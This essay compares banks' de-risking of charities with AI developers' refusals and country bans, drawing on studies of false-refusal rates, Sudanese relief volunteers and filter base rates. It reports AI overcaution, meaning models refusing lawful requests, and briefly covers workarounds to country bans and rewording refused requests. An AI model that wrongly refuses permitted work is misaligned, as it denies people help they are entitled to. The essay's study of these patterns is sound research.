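Developers lose money when they refuse paying customers who can go to a competitor. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interventions by its safeguards. People who use a routing service are not typical customers because they may already be inclined to switch, but a developer can lose them quickly for the same reason. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic may have planned some loosening before the complaints began, since it had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

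The quick reversal on hidden limits is better evidence that complaints work. Critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the limits, and they won a visible notice while the restriction stayed in place.

Charities have less of this leverage. The people who complained about Fable 5 included well-known researchers and developers who test models for a living, and they could tell when an answer was worse than it should have been. A relief group with one subscription brings in very little revenue, and its staff may have nothing to compare an answer with. If a model writes a vague appeal letter for the clinic in Yemen, the staff may conclude that the model isn't very good at Arabic.

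## Do AI systems turn away legitimate charity and conflict-relief work?

There is little direct evidence on this question. A direct test would give models the work that charities do, such as writing an appeal for a clinic in Gaza, advising a family on sending money to Somalia or explaining the sanctions rules for Afghanistan, and count the refusals. None of the studies discussed below was designed to do this. Most tested models on other requests, such as opinions on wars or help with breaking unfair rules, and one asked relief volunteers in Sudan how they use AI. The results suggest where wrongful refusals might occur, but they don't provide a refusal rate for a letter like the Yemen charity's.

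The easiest exclusion to document is geographic. AI companies don't offer their services in some places, including several where charities have had great trouble with banks.

### Countries without a service

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of supported countries. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* covers the API, which organisations use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* covers Claude generally. Either list may have changed since then.

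| Country or territory | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Yes | No |
| Somalia | Yes | No |
| South Sudan | Yes | No |
| Sudan | Yes | No |
| Yemen | Yes | No |
| Syria | No | No |
| Iraq | Yes | Yes |
| Lebanon | Yes | Yes |
| Palestine | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic left out thirteen countries that OpenAI supported. The eight not shown in the table were the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar and Nicaragua. Eleven of the thirteen have had a civil war or an insurgency in the past decade. Anthropic's list did include some places at war, such as Ukraine, Burkina Faso, Niger and Palestine. But a relief group's field office is much more likely than an ordinary business to be somewhere that Claude is unavailable.

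A rule that excludes a whole country is the closest AI equivalent of de-risking in the strict sense, because it treats a children's hospital in Aden the same as a militia. The motive may differ, though, and neither list gives reasons for leaving a country out. Anthropic has cited legal, regulatory and security risks for its regional limits in general, but a company might also stay out of a poor country because few people there can pay. US law is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI is also American and supported all thirteen countries.

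Sanctions explain Syria's absence less well than they once did. The United States ended its broad sanctions programme on the country in mid-2025, while keeping sanctions on the former president, Bashar al-Assad, his associates and some others. Most of a year later, Syria was still missing from both lists. The reason may be export controls, worry about the people still under sanctions, or that the companies have been slow to update them, and a Syrian relief group has no way to tell which.

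These restrictions depend on where the user is, regardless of the request. A charity's London office can ask Claude for an appeal about Yemen, but its partner in Yemen can't legitimately use Claude for anything. Sharing the London office's account would put that account at risk, and OpenAI likewise warns that it may block or suspend the accounts of people who use or offer its services outside the listed countries. The restrictions therefore mainly affect local groups in the countries that receive aid, and the banking surveys also failed to reach these groups.

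### What relief volunteers in Sudan use AI for

Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms give some idea of what such groups could lose. This network of more than 700 local groups and over 26,000 volunteers runs community kitchens, arranges medical care and helps displaced people during the war that began in April 2023. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 of the groups and then interviewed 15 volunteers, nine of whom used AI in their relief work.

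Of the 89 respondents, 49 used generative AI for this work. Their most common tasks were translation (22 of the 49), data analysis (21) and social media content (20). Volunteers also used AI to write documents for funders, most of whom work in English. The Yemen charity wants similar help. One volunteer needed to know whether shadows would fall on the solar panels at a dialysis centre. He had no measuring tape and doubted he could go back, so he asked Gemini on the spot and later discussed its answer with the engineer. Another volunteer asked chatbots for activities to help children frightened by gunfire.

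Volunteers mostly described barriers of safety, connectivity and cost. Only 45% of respondents agreed that their internet connection was stable enough for these tools, and 39% that their groups could afford them. A volunteer who had worked on the front line said that at the time "having a phone was itself a crime", because fighters searched phones for signs of support for the other side. Among the 30 respondents who did not use AI, the most common reasons were not knowing how (8), distrust of the output (7) and an unreliable connection (5).

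That list does not include refusals, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because the questionnaire had no option for a refused request or a blocked account apart from "Other". Someone who gave up on AI after a refusal might have ticked distrust instead.

The interviews are a little more informative. If a model refused one in 20 of a volunteer's requests, the volunteer would have a 92% chance of meeting at least one refusal over 50 requests. Some of the nine users would then probably have had a refusal to describe in an interview of 45 minutes or more about their use of AI. The interviews could easily have missed a refusal rate of one in 1,000, or vague answers that nobody recognised as refusals. Ali and colleagues filed just one passage from the interviews under payment, currency and platform restrictions.

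Twelve of the 49 users said they used Claude, although Anthropic's list did not include Sudan in April 2026. They may have been abroad, used a colleague's account or disguised their location, or Anthropic may have added Sudan before the survey. If some were getting round the restriction, that would be displacement, and they could lose access in the middle of an emergency.

Some volunteers withhold details from AI systems. One leaves names and budgets out of his requests and adds them by hand afterwards because he fears that someone could misuse or expose them. This habit might also keep the name of an armed group from setting off a classifier, but it removes facts that could help a model identify the work as genuine.

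Using AI can also make donors distrust a group. Ali and colleagues describe a team that wrote a project proposal and used AI only to organise it and make tables, but the donor suspected that AI had written all of it. They don't establish whether the team lost the funding. A group that can't afford a translator may have to either submit a proposal in poor English or use AI and risk the donor's suspicion.

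The volunteers in the survey do not represent the whole network. They were recruited through existing contacts, and people without a phone, an internet connection or a safe place to talk were the least likely to take part. A blocked request would also matter least to these people, because they can rarely send requests at all.

### How much refusal rates depend on the request

Laboratory tests count refusals precisely, but on requests that few charities would make. The 21 open models in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas had very different false refusal rates on the same prompts.

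A model's refusal rate also varies with the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which are designed to resemble dangerous requests. It refused 4.22% in XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts of similar structure, and 2.80% in BOLD, which draws on Wikipedia. A request for an appeal letter that mentions an armed group may resemble the OR-Bench prompts more than the BOLD ones, but none of these rates shows how often the model would refuse such a request.

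If false refusals and harmful compliance are generally as unrelated as they were in that audit, developers might be able to wrongly refuse fewer charities without helping more terrorists. But 21 models are too few to settle the matter. By the usual formula, the result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.46 to 0.41.

An earlier study of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, cited in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), found a strong trade-off, with a correlation of 0.89 between models' safety scores and their rates of over-refusal. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both also compare products from different developers, so they are poor evidence of what would happen if one developer loosened one filter.

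### Questions about Gaza

A better test for relief work would keep the form of the request the same and show whether a conflict makes a model refuse. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave models short biographies of invented users, followed by survey questions on ten political topics, including the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, to be answered on a five-point scale. Five models refused at least 1% of these questions on the first attempt.

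| Model | Refusals, all topics | Most-refused topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Gaza (59%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Abortion (72%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Abortion (23%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Abortion (30%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Abortion (17%) |

The two Llama models mostly refused questions about Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely refused those about climate, healthcare and gun control. Llama 3.1 8B, which refused most often on Gaza, is small and old. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model, refused only 4.5% of the questions about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine, its lowest rates for any topics. The subject of war evidently does not affect every model in the same way.

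Even the 59% is not a refusal rate for relief work. A model that won't rate its agreement with a political statement about Gaza may be staying out of politics, as many users would prefer, and may still be willing to write an appeal for a hospital there. Another part of the study suggests that the subject alone did not cause the refusals. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left out the biographies and varied the wording of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers on every topic, including Gaza, with retries where needed.

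### Who seems to be asking

The banking surveys could not separate the effect of a charity's religion from the effect of where it works. Researchers can do this more easily with a model, because they can keep the request the same and change only the description of the user.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, on completing 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Qwen never refused, but compared with the White man, Gemma refused the Black man 7.5 percentage points more often and the Singaporean man 1.8 points less often.

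Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The others were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute the pattern to safety filters that react to words about identity. Another possible explanation is that the introduction included the phrase "I need help with this", which could make it look as though part of the message was missing.

That explanation can't account for the gap between the men, because the phrase was the same for all three. Mentioning an identity affected the service, even if caution about harm was not the cause. A user could probably get past such an evasion with one more message. But an appeal letter has to state who is asking for money, so a charity can't avoid the problem by leaving out its identity.

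Other results do not show that models consistently refuse minority users more often. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of questions from users described as Indigenous and between 25% and 31% from every other racial group, including Arab users. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users most often. None of the study's user biographies described the user as Muslim.

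An earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which Haq and Saldías built on, is more worrying for field offices. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B served users worse, including by withholding information more often, when a biography described them as less fluent in English, less educated or from outside the United States. Many local aid workers would fit at least one of those descriptions. But all three models are long out of date, and the test used multiple-choice questions about facts.

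Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded. They wrote 800 templates for abusive requests, such as an essay arguing that members of some group are unfit for good jobs, and filled in 41 different groups. Among the religious groups, the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. These refusals protected Muslims from abuse better than they protected Taoists, and did not turn away Muslim users.

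Such protection could still hurt Muslim charities if it made a model more likely to refuse any prompt that mentions Muslims. Llama-3.1-8B does seem to have had this problem with harmless prompts about Jewish people. Its next-highest refusal rate in the same test was 11.52%, for Latinos, so its rate for Muslims can't have been higher than that, and its average was 8.61%. Any penalty for mentioning Muslims was therefore modest in that model, at least in short statements unrelated to fundraising.

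### Aid that breaks the law

Refusing some humanitarian requests is not over-refusal, because the aid itself is illegal. *Blind Refusal*, by Pattison and colleagues, tests whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't, using 1,290 invented cases in which a user wants help breaking a rule. Most of the rules were plainly unjust, came from an illegitimate authority, were unfairly applied or called for an obvious exception. The rest were fair and served as a comparison.

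Across 18 model configurations, the models helped with 24.6% of requests to break a bad rule or make a justified exception, compared with 4.2% of requests involving fair rules. The fairness of the rule therefore made some difference. The models still refused 59.6% of the time when a helpful answer would have required no dangerous knowledge, so the need for such knowledge does not explain all the refusals.

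In one case, a volunteer leaves water in the desert for refugees, which a new law has made a crime, and asks for help hiding a trip into a closed area. GPT-5.4 Mini declined, but offered to draft a message to civil liberties organisations, look into legal protections for aid work and suggest established groups with legal support.

Pattison and colleagues see it as a failure of moral reasoning when a model refuses to help break a rule without considering whether the rule deserves obedience. One objection is that a model can't check the user's story, and a smuggler could tell the same one. A model that is more willing to help can also help users break fair rules. Grok-4 helped most often when the rule was bad, in 58.0% of cases, but it also helped in 33.5% of cases when the rule was fair.

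The help that GPT-5.4 Mini offered may matter more to lawful charities than the help it withheld, because it treated the aid as legitimate and objected only to the evasion. This is one reply from one small model, and the study can't show how common such replies are to lawful requests, because it deliberately excluded lawful ways of challenging a rule, such as drafting a complaint. It would also have excluded a charity's question about how to apply for a sanctions licence.

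### How strong is the case for repeated exclusion?

The case is strongest for local groups in countries that a developer doesn't serve. A relief committee in Mogadishu may depend on a remittance company that several banks have dropped, and may also be unable to use Claude. But it could use OpenAI's models, since OpenAI lists Somalia as a supported country, or run an open model if it had the equipment. The committee would lose one of several suppliers, whereas the Somali remittance companies were losing one of the last banks willing to serve them.

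Current models probably do not routinely refuse requests just because they mention a war. Relief volunteers in Sudan use them for everyday work, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was more willing to answer questions about Gaza than about most other topics. Models could well still refuse some lawful appeals, particularly those that combine money, an armed group and a country under sanctions, but none of these studies tested that combination. The studies also did not compare requests from Muslim charities with the same requests from other charities, so they neither confirm nor refute the suspicion that AI systems treat Muslim charities worse.

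A low refusal rate could still affect many people. If half of the 26,000 volunteers in Sudan's network each made 50 requests a year, a 1% refusal rate would mean 6,500 refusals. Most of these would be a nuisance if the volunteers could get help by rewording their requests, but they would amount to exclusion if the same groups' appeals failed every time.

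## Where does the comparison between banks and AI developers hold?

The case for expecting AI developers to repeat the banks' treatment of charities can be set out in five steps.

1. A firm that serves a harmful customer bears a large cost.
2. When the firm refuses an honest customer, the customer bears most of the cost.
3. The firm cannot cheaply tell the two apart.
4. It may therefore refuse whole categories of customers or requests.
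5. The people it refuses have few alternatives.

Steps 1 to 3 give a firm a motive to refuse by category. How much damage the refusals do then depends on the supply of alternatives, since someone who can find another provider in ten minutes is hardly excluded. The banking record supports all five steps, but several hold only partly for AI developers.

### Who pays for a mistake

A bank moves the money itself, and specific laws require it to freeze, reject or report certain payments. Regulators can fine it for missing one. American sanctions also apply to AI developers, so a developer cannot legally sell a subscription to a listed organisation. But financial institutions must also monitor payments and report suspicious ones, while a developer has no equivalent duty to search its users' letters for terrorist fundraising. It still has to worry about bad publicity and lawsuits with unpredictable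 outcomes, but these consequences are less certain than those a bank faces.

Text is also further removed from harm than a payment. An appeal letter raises no money until someone publishes it, donors respond, and a bank or courier moves the money, and somebody else may notice a problem at each stage. An armed group can probably find a member who writes well, but it would have much more trouble replacing a bank account. Refusing to write a suspicious letter therefore usually prevents less harm than stopping a suspicious payment, which weakens the case for AI developers to refuse when in doubt.

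In both industries, honest customers suffer most of the harm from a wrongful refusal, but a bank's refusal harms them far more. The British human rights group whose bank closed its only account could not pay its staff. If a model declines to translate a charity's fundraising letter, the charity still has its money and files and can use the model for other work. The letter will probably raise about as much if a translator finishes it two days later. Even people whose individual accounts Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

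### What a bank knows and what a model knows

A bank has a charity's registration papers, its directors' names and often years of payment records. It can find out more, but in the earlier example another $1,500 of checking would have wiped out the bank's profit on the account.

A model often has only the conversation to judge a request by, but rereading the request or passing it to a second model costs very little. At an illustrative price of one cent per reading, $1,500 would pay for 150,000 second readings. A model can also ask the user a question and get an answer in seconds, while a charity may wait weeks between letters from a compliance officer.

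Reading a request more closely can't establish who sent it. An impostor can quote a real charity's registration number, and a model that looks up the number will find a real charity. A developer may therefore be worse placed than a bank when everything depends on the user's identity. But when the wording is enough to show that a request is harmless, the developer can check it with less work than any bank needs to check a customer, and it has little excuse for refusing the request because of its topic.

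Identity checks could narrow that gap. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an anonymous copy of an Anthropic help page, describes checks that the company was introducing for a few uses in 2026. If these checks become more common, a charity could use them to show that it is genuine. But a director whose name resembles one on a sanctions list might fail them, a problem that banks already have.

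### Refusing by category

Developers exclude whole countries, and as with banks, companies under the same law have made different choices. Deeb (2026), in *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that Gemini became directly available there in September 2026, after years of restrictions linked to sanctions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* still left Syria out in mid-2026. Microsoft's app store also began to work for some Syrians in September but stayed blocked for others, and The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft Store returns to Syria amid easing limits* notes that Microsoft had not explained why. American policy had already eased, so companies could reconsider what they offered, but each had to decide whether a small market was worth the legal work.

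Refusal by topic is different, because it often seems to be an accident of training. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless sentence-completion prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, but none of the Swahili versions. The study suggests that English words triggered the refusals regardless of what the prompts meant, though it could not observe the mechanism. A charity that met such a refusal would be much like one whose payment was blocked because it contained the word "Syria". But Barclays dropped its remittance companies deliberately, while it is hard to imagine OpenAI wanting a model that refuses in one language what it accepts in another, and a developer can correct such an error without giving up anything it values.

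### Other models and other routes

A cross-border payment fails if any bank on the route stops it, whereas a charity can ask another model if the first refuses to write its letter. In the earlier example, four banks that each independently stopped 5% of payments together stopped about 19%. If four models each independently refused 5% of lawful letters, all four would refuse only one letter in 160,000.

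The models' refusals are not really independent, since developers train on similar material and worry about similar bad publicity. If all four refused the same letters, the charity would fail once in 20 attempts. Even so, a second model often helps. In the Swahili study, Gemini refused none of the prompts that GPT-5.2 refused.

Rewording a refused request also helps, but it can change what the user gets. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, turned 265 refused requests for usable material into requests for an explanation of the same topic, and models then answered 263 of them. A charity that needs an appeal to send could find this less useful, because it would get only an explanation of how appeals work.

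Customers switch between AI developers less than they could. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software send requests to many companies' models and name a substitute in case one is unavailable. The four popular apps it examined each used a mix of models. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its previous Sonnet model fell while use of rival models did not obviously change, which suggests that many customers stayed with one developer. The data are from early 2025 and come mostly from programming and role-playing apps. A relief group with one subscription may be less inclined than these customers to try another model, or may not realise that another would have fulfilled its request.

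Access to an open-weight model is harder to lose because its developer publishes the trained model, and anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy without an account that a company could close. Training can still make the model refuse requests, as the open models tested by Al Hasan and Biswas did. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models this way and also runs a free chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) used the company's own usage data to estimate DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all places where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives the share as about 23% in Syria and about 25% in Iran.

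These figures are consistent with displacement, but restrictions are not the only cause. DeepSeek is free, and it is the default chatbot on many phones made by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Some governments have tried to limit its use over alleged security risks. A relief group that entered patient lists into it would have to consider those risks, which it might have avoided if an American service had been available.

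People in barred countries may gain nothing by switching between American AI companies. In October 2026, Iranians who opened the ChatGPT app began to see a message that their country was not supported. Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026) reports that Iran's communications ministry had until then kept the app working by routing traffic around the block. This workaround had served the whole country, but it failed within hours. Gemini, Grok and Claude also bar Iranian users, so the American companies' refusals overlap almost completely.

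### The record on workarounds

Some evidence suggests that country bans barely reduce use. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for ChatGPT's influence on scientific papers posted before peer review. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that early ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT in about 22% of new papers from China, where OpenAI did not offer the service, and in 11% of those from countries with legal access.

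In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, before rival products appeared, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access, but a gap opened later. China supplied over 80% of the papers from countries without access, so the result is largely about Chinese scientists, many of whom had strong reason to want help with English. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use where OpenAI barred it. They concluded that the restrictions had been ineffective in science. That may be too strong, because Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more without the restrictions.

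The study is dated. It covers an early version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI took further steps against users in unsupported countries in July 2024. But its account of the workarounds is still useful. People bought approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. Bao and colleagues warn that scientists may be better than other workers at finding such routes, or more determined to find them. A relief committee in Syria might also get access this way, but the developer could close its account at any time.

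GitHub, a site where developers share code, restricted some services in Iran from July 2019 until January 2021, when it announced that it had obtained an American licence. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,743 Iranian developers and found that 34% stopped contributing during the restrictions. About 96% of those who stopped later returned. However, the study left out anyone with no contributions in 2022, which would remove most people who had quit for good. The share who stopped was therefore probably higher than 34%, and the return rate lower than 96%. Programmers also ought to be better than most people at getting round a block, so the share who stop may be higher among other users.

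Workarounds also help the people a ban is meant to stop. Anthropic has complained that companies from the regions it excludes kept accessing Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere.

### When a developer becomes more like a bank

Banning a user's account is more like closing a bank account than refusing a prompt is. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 for every 100 appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3 for every 100. The company does not say how many banned accounts belonged to spammers, how many to people in unsupported countries and how many, if any, to charities.

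Aid workers may be more exposed to such bans than most users because they travel. Anthropic can ban users for creating an account from an unsupported location. OpenAI blocks people who use a payment method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. It also warns that people who have connected from such a country may still get an error after going home, and suggests clearing the browser's stored data to fix it.

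When a few developers supply the models behind many products, a charity can have fewer alternatives than it seems to. It may buy translation software from one company and grant-writing software from another without knowing that both send its text to the same model. The model's developer is then rather like a correspondent bank. It has no dealings with the charity and sees little beyond the message, but it can refuse the request. If several developers shared a safeguard classifier, the effect would be similar, because a letter refused by one model would probably be refused by the others too.

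AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text, could remove much of the remaining difference. If a charity told an agent to pay a fuel supplier in Yemen, wrongly refusing could delay the fuel, and wrongly agreeing could send money to an armed group. The payment would still have to pass through the banks, so the agent would be one more party that could refuse it. In the earlier example, a fifth party that stopped 5% of payments would raise the failure rate from about 19% to 23%. An agent that published an appeal would also remove a step where a person might have noticed something wrong.

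### Three requests

Suppose a user asks a model to write a fundraising appeal for a hospital that a registered charity runs in Yemen. The model should write it, even if an armed group holds villages nearby. An impostor could make the same request, but would gain no money from a letter that names the charity and directs donors to its official donation page. If the user wants the money paid into a personal account instead, the model has a good reason to ask why. The lesson from banking applies fully here, because the only reason to refuse the original request would be the hospital's location.

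A charity might instead ask how it can lawfully send money to an area that a listed terrorist group controls. A useful answer would tell the charity what a regulator would want it to know, such as which humanitarian exemptions and licences may apply, how to find a licensed money transfer operator and what records a bank will expect. Because the rules differ between countries, the answer should also advise the charity to consult a lawyer before it pays anyone. The request sounds more dangerous because it involves moving money towards a terrorist group, but a refusal could leave the charity with cash as the only method it understands. The lesson from banking applies here too, as long as the user wants to follow the rules. If the user asks how to disguise the destination or get money to the group itself, the model should decline that part.

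A refusal to write a fundraising appeal for an unnamed armed group's "families fund" would be based on more than the charity's location, because the group is connected to the fund itself. Payments to families can also reward attacks, as the plaintiffs in the Arab Bank case argued about the "martyrdom operations" payments. If the group is listed, helping it would be a crime however the money was spent. But "armed group" could also describe a national army's veterans, whose widows may have a lawful charity.

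Before writing the appeal, the model should ask which group is involved, who controls the fund and who receives the money. Answering would take an honest user a minute or two. A user can lie, but an appeal has to tell donors whom they are paying, so a false answer would produce either a letter for the wrong fund or one that defrauds donors. If the group is on a terrorist list, or the user will not name it, the model should refuse.

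## How can the harm done by refusals be measured?

Banks closed charities' accounts for years without anyone keeping count. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* cites American regulators' lack of uniform rules for reporting closures as a key reason hard data are scarce. The lack of data worked against charities. According to Just Security, Treasury officials sometimes doubted that the closures amounted to a meaningful trend. When the Charity & Security Network complained, the Treasury "seemed empathetic" but wanted data, Thomson Reuters reports, so the Network got a grant and produced the 2017 survey itself. AI developers' refusals could go unmeasured in the same way.

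### What banks did not have to record

Congress required the Treasury Department's 2023 strategy to include a formal review of banks' reporting requirements. The strategy recommended analysing the notices banks send when they close the accounts of nonprofits and money service businesses, including how much warning they give (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). These notices could show who lost an account and when, but they would be less useful for finding out why, since banks often give no reason. They would also miss delayed payments, the most common problem.

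The government's data on remittances had similar gaps. In 2014, regulators began requiring banks to report on remittances to help enforce consumer protection rules. These reports left out transfers for money transfer operators, and GAO found that they also omitted destination countries. By early 2018, 24 states had adopted a separate report for the operators, and 12 of those states required figures by country. But operators did not have to distinguish money sent through banks from money sent as cash. GAO recommended that the Treasury assess whether the shift to cash was weakening its ability to monitor crime.

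An auditor can get some of the missing information by asking banks. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over the risk of breaking anti-money-laundering rules. This figure doesn't measure how likely a customer was to lose an account, because a bank that closed one account counts as much as a bank that closed a thousand.

Analysts have also used complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. One consulting firm found a marked rise in complaints between March 2022 and October 2024. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost accounts in recent months. But complaints can rise because of publicity as well as closures, and charities will rarely appear in consumer data. Counting angry posts about AI refusals would have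 similar weaknesses.

### Measuring the damage indirectly

Economists lack records of closures, so they have looked for the effects of de-risking in payments and trade. They can't simply compare countries that banks avoid with other countries, because the avoided countries are often poor or at war and might receive fewer payments anyway.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) compared changes in payments to countries newly added to FATF's "greylist", its public list of countries with weak controls, with changes in payments to other countries. It used monthly counts of customer payments sent from 2004 to 2014 over SWIFT, the main messaging network between banks. The study relied on the timing of the greylist, which FATF normally changes only in February, June and October. If a war breaks out in a country in March, for example, the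 country cannot join the list until June.

Listed countries received about 8% to 10% fewer payments, but with the fullest set of controls, the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from under 1% to about 15%. The number of payments they sent did not consistently change.

If these countries had mainly lost correspondent banks, payments in both directions should have fallen. A fall only in incoming payments fits better with foreign banks stopping particular transfers, which is what charities describe. Banks may have been right to stop some of those transfers. However, payments also fell for countries on the mildest tier of the list, for which FATF had not called for extra checks.

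The data don't include amounts, and they record each leg of a payment separately. A payment from Kenya to the United States through London can appear as two payments, one from Kenya to Britain and one from Britain to the United States. The data also don't distinguish a charity's transfer from a payment for computer parts.

In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) measured the harm to individual firms when local banks lost correspondent banks. They asked banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey which correspondents they had lost, and mapped the banks' branches. They then compared exporters near an affected branch with similar exporters in places where no branch had yet lost a correspondent. Many of the losses followed stricter American enforcement, including the $8.9 billion penalty against BNP Paribas in 2014 for breaking sanctions.

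Firms in affected places were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely four years later. Their exports were 53.2% lower after two years. Extra sales at home offset only part of the drop in exports, and after four years the firms employed 11.8% fewer people. There was no sign in the main analysis that these firms and the comparison firms had been diverging before the loss, though there were small differences when a second method was used.

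A later version of the study matched firms to their main bank instead of to nearby branches. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas reprinted by IPP Media, reports that the likelihood of exporting fell by 5.2 points at first and by 19.8 points after four years. The long-run effect is therefore quite uncertain, though large in both versions. *Broken Relationships*, the final version of the paper, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that some firms closed.

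These were exporters, but charities' transfers depend on the same kind of banking links. The exporters suffered when their own bank lost its link abroad, even if no bank rejected them as customers. A count of rejected customers would have missed them, and most of the damage came after the first year, too late for an early count to include.

Measuring the benefits of tighter controls is just as important. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses the staggered timing of FATF's country evaluations to estimate the effects of stronger controls. They reduced trade between countries by 4% on average but raised foreign direct investment by 8%. According to the abstract, detected money laundering cases rose by 37%, with no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. Detected cases could rise because detection improved, even if laundering did not fall, so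 the increase is only a partial measure of the benefit.

Prices are another indirect measure. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that money laundering risks raise the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Prices can measure the burden on customers who still send money, but not the loss to a charity that can no longer send any.

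### Rare misuse and frequent false alarms

A filter that rarely errs can still block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
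| **Legitimate** | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

The filter stops about 505 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If *b* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it flags, the ratio is

*f*(1 − *b*) / *tb*

Catching every malicious request would lower the ratio only to 500. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.5% would lower it to about 50, and so would a tenfold rise in malicious requests.

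A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts can greatly overstate how often the same filter's flags are right in use. With 500 of each, it would flag 495 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. Among the million requests above, of which only 100 are malicious, 0.2% of its flags are right. Overall accuracy is misleading too. The filter judges 95% of the million requests correctly, but switching it off would raise that to 99.99% while letting every malicious request through.

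The developer could measure false alarms much more easily than misses. If its staff read 1,000 flagged requests, they would expect to find about two malicious ones. The one malicious request it missed is among 949,906 unflagged requests, and reading 1,000 of those would almost certainly turn up nothing. Developers therefore have to estimate the catch rate largely from harmful prompts invented by testers or from misuse discovered in other ways, and real attackers may behave differently.

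Many people would accept a ratio of 505 to 1 for a filter that prevented a mass-casualty attack. The same ratio is much harder to defend for one that blocks fundraising letters, because a bank or donor may still stop the money later.

### A matched-pair test for charity work

Relief workers should write the tasks for a matched-pair test. These could include an appeal letter, a report to a donor or a contract with a fuel supplier. Jordan found that the classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, so existing prompts are of limited use for testing current models.

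Each task then needs a copy that differs in one detail. One version might name Yemen and the other Peru. Peru also has a group on the US terrorist list, the Shining Path, so both versions can mention a listed group nearby. In another pair, the charity might be called Al-Noor Relief in one version and Light Relief, its English equivalent, in the other. A third pair might give the same request in Arabic and English, with a second translator checking that the meaning has not changed.

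Tests need to change these details separately. Haq and Saldías found that Gemma refused more often when a user said he was Black, but that instructions written in African American English brought refusals close to zero. If an Arabic name made refusals more likely and writing in Arabic made them less likely, a test that changed both at once might find no difference.

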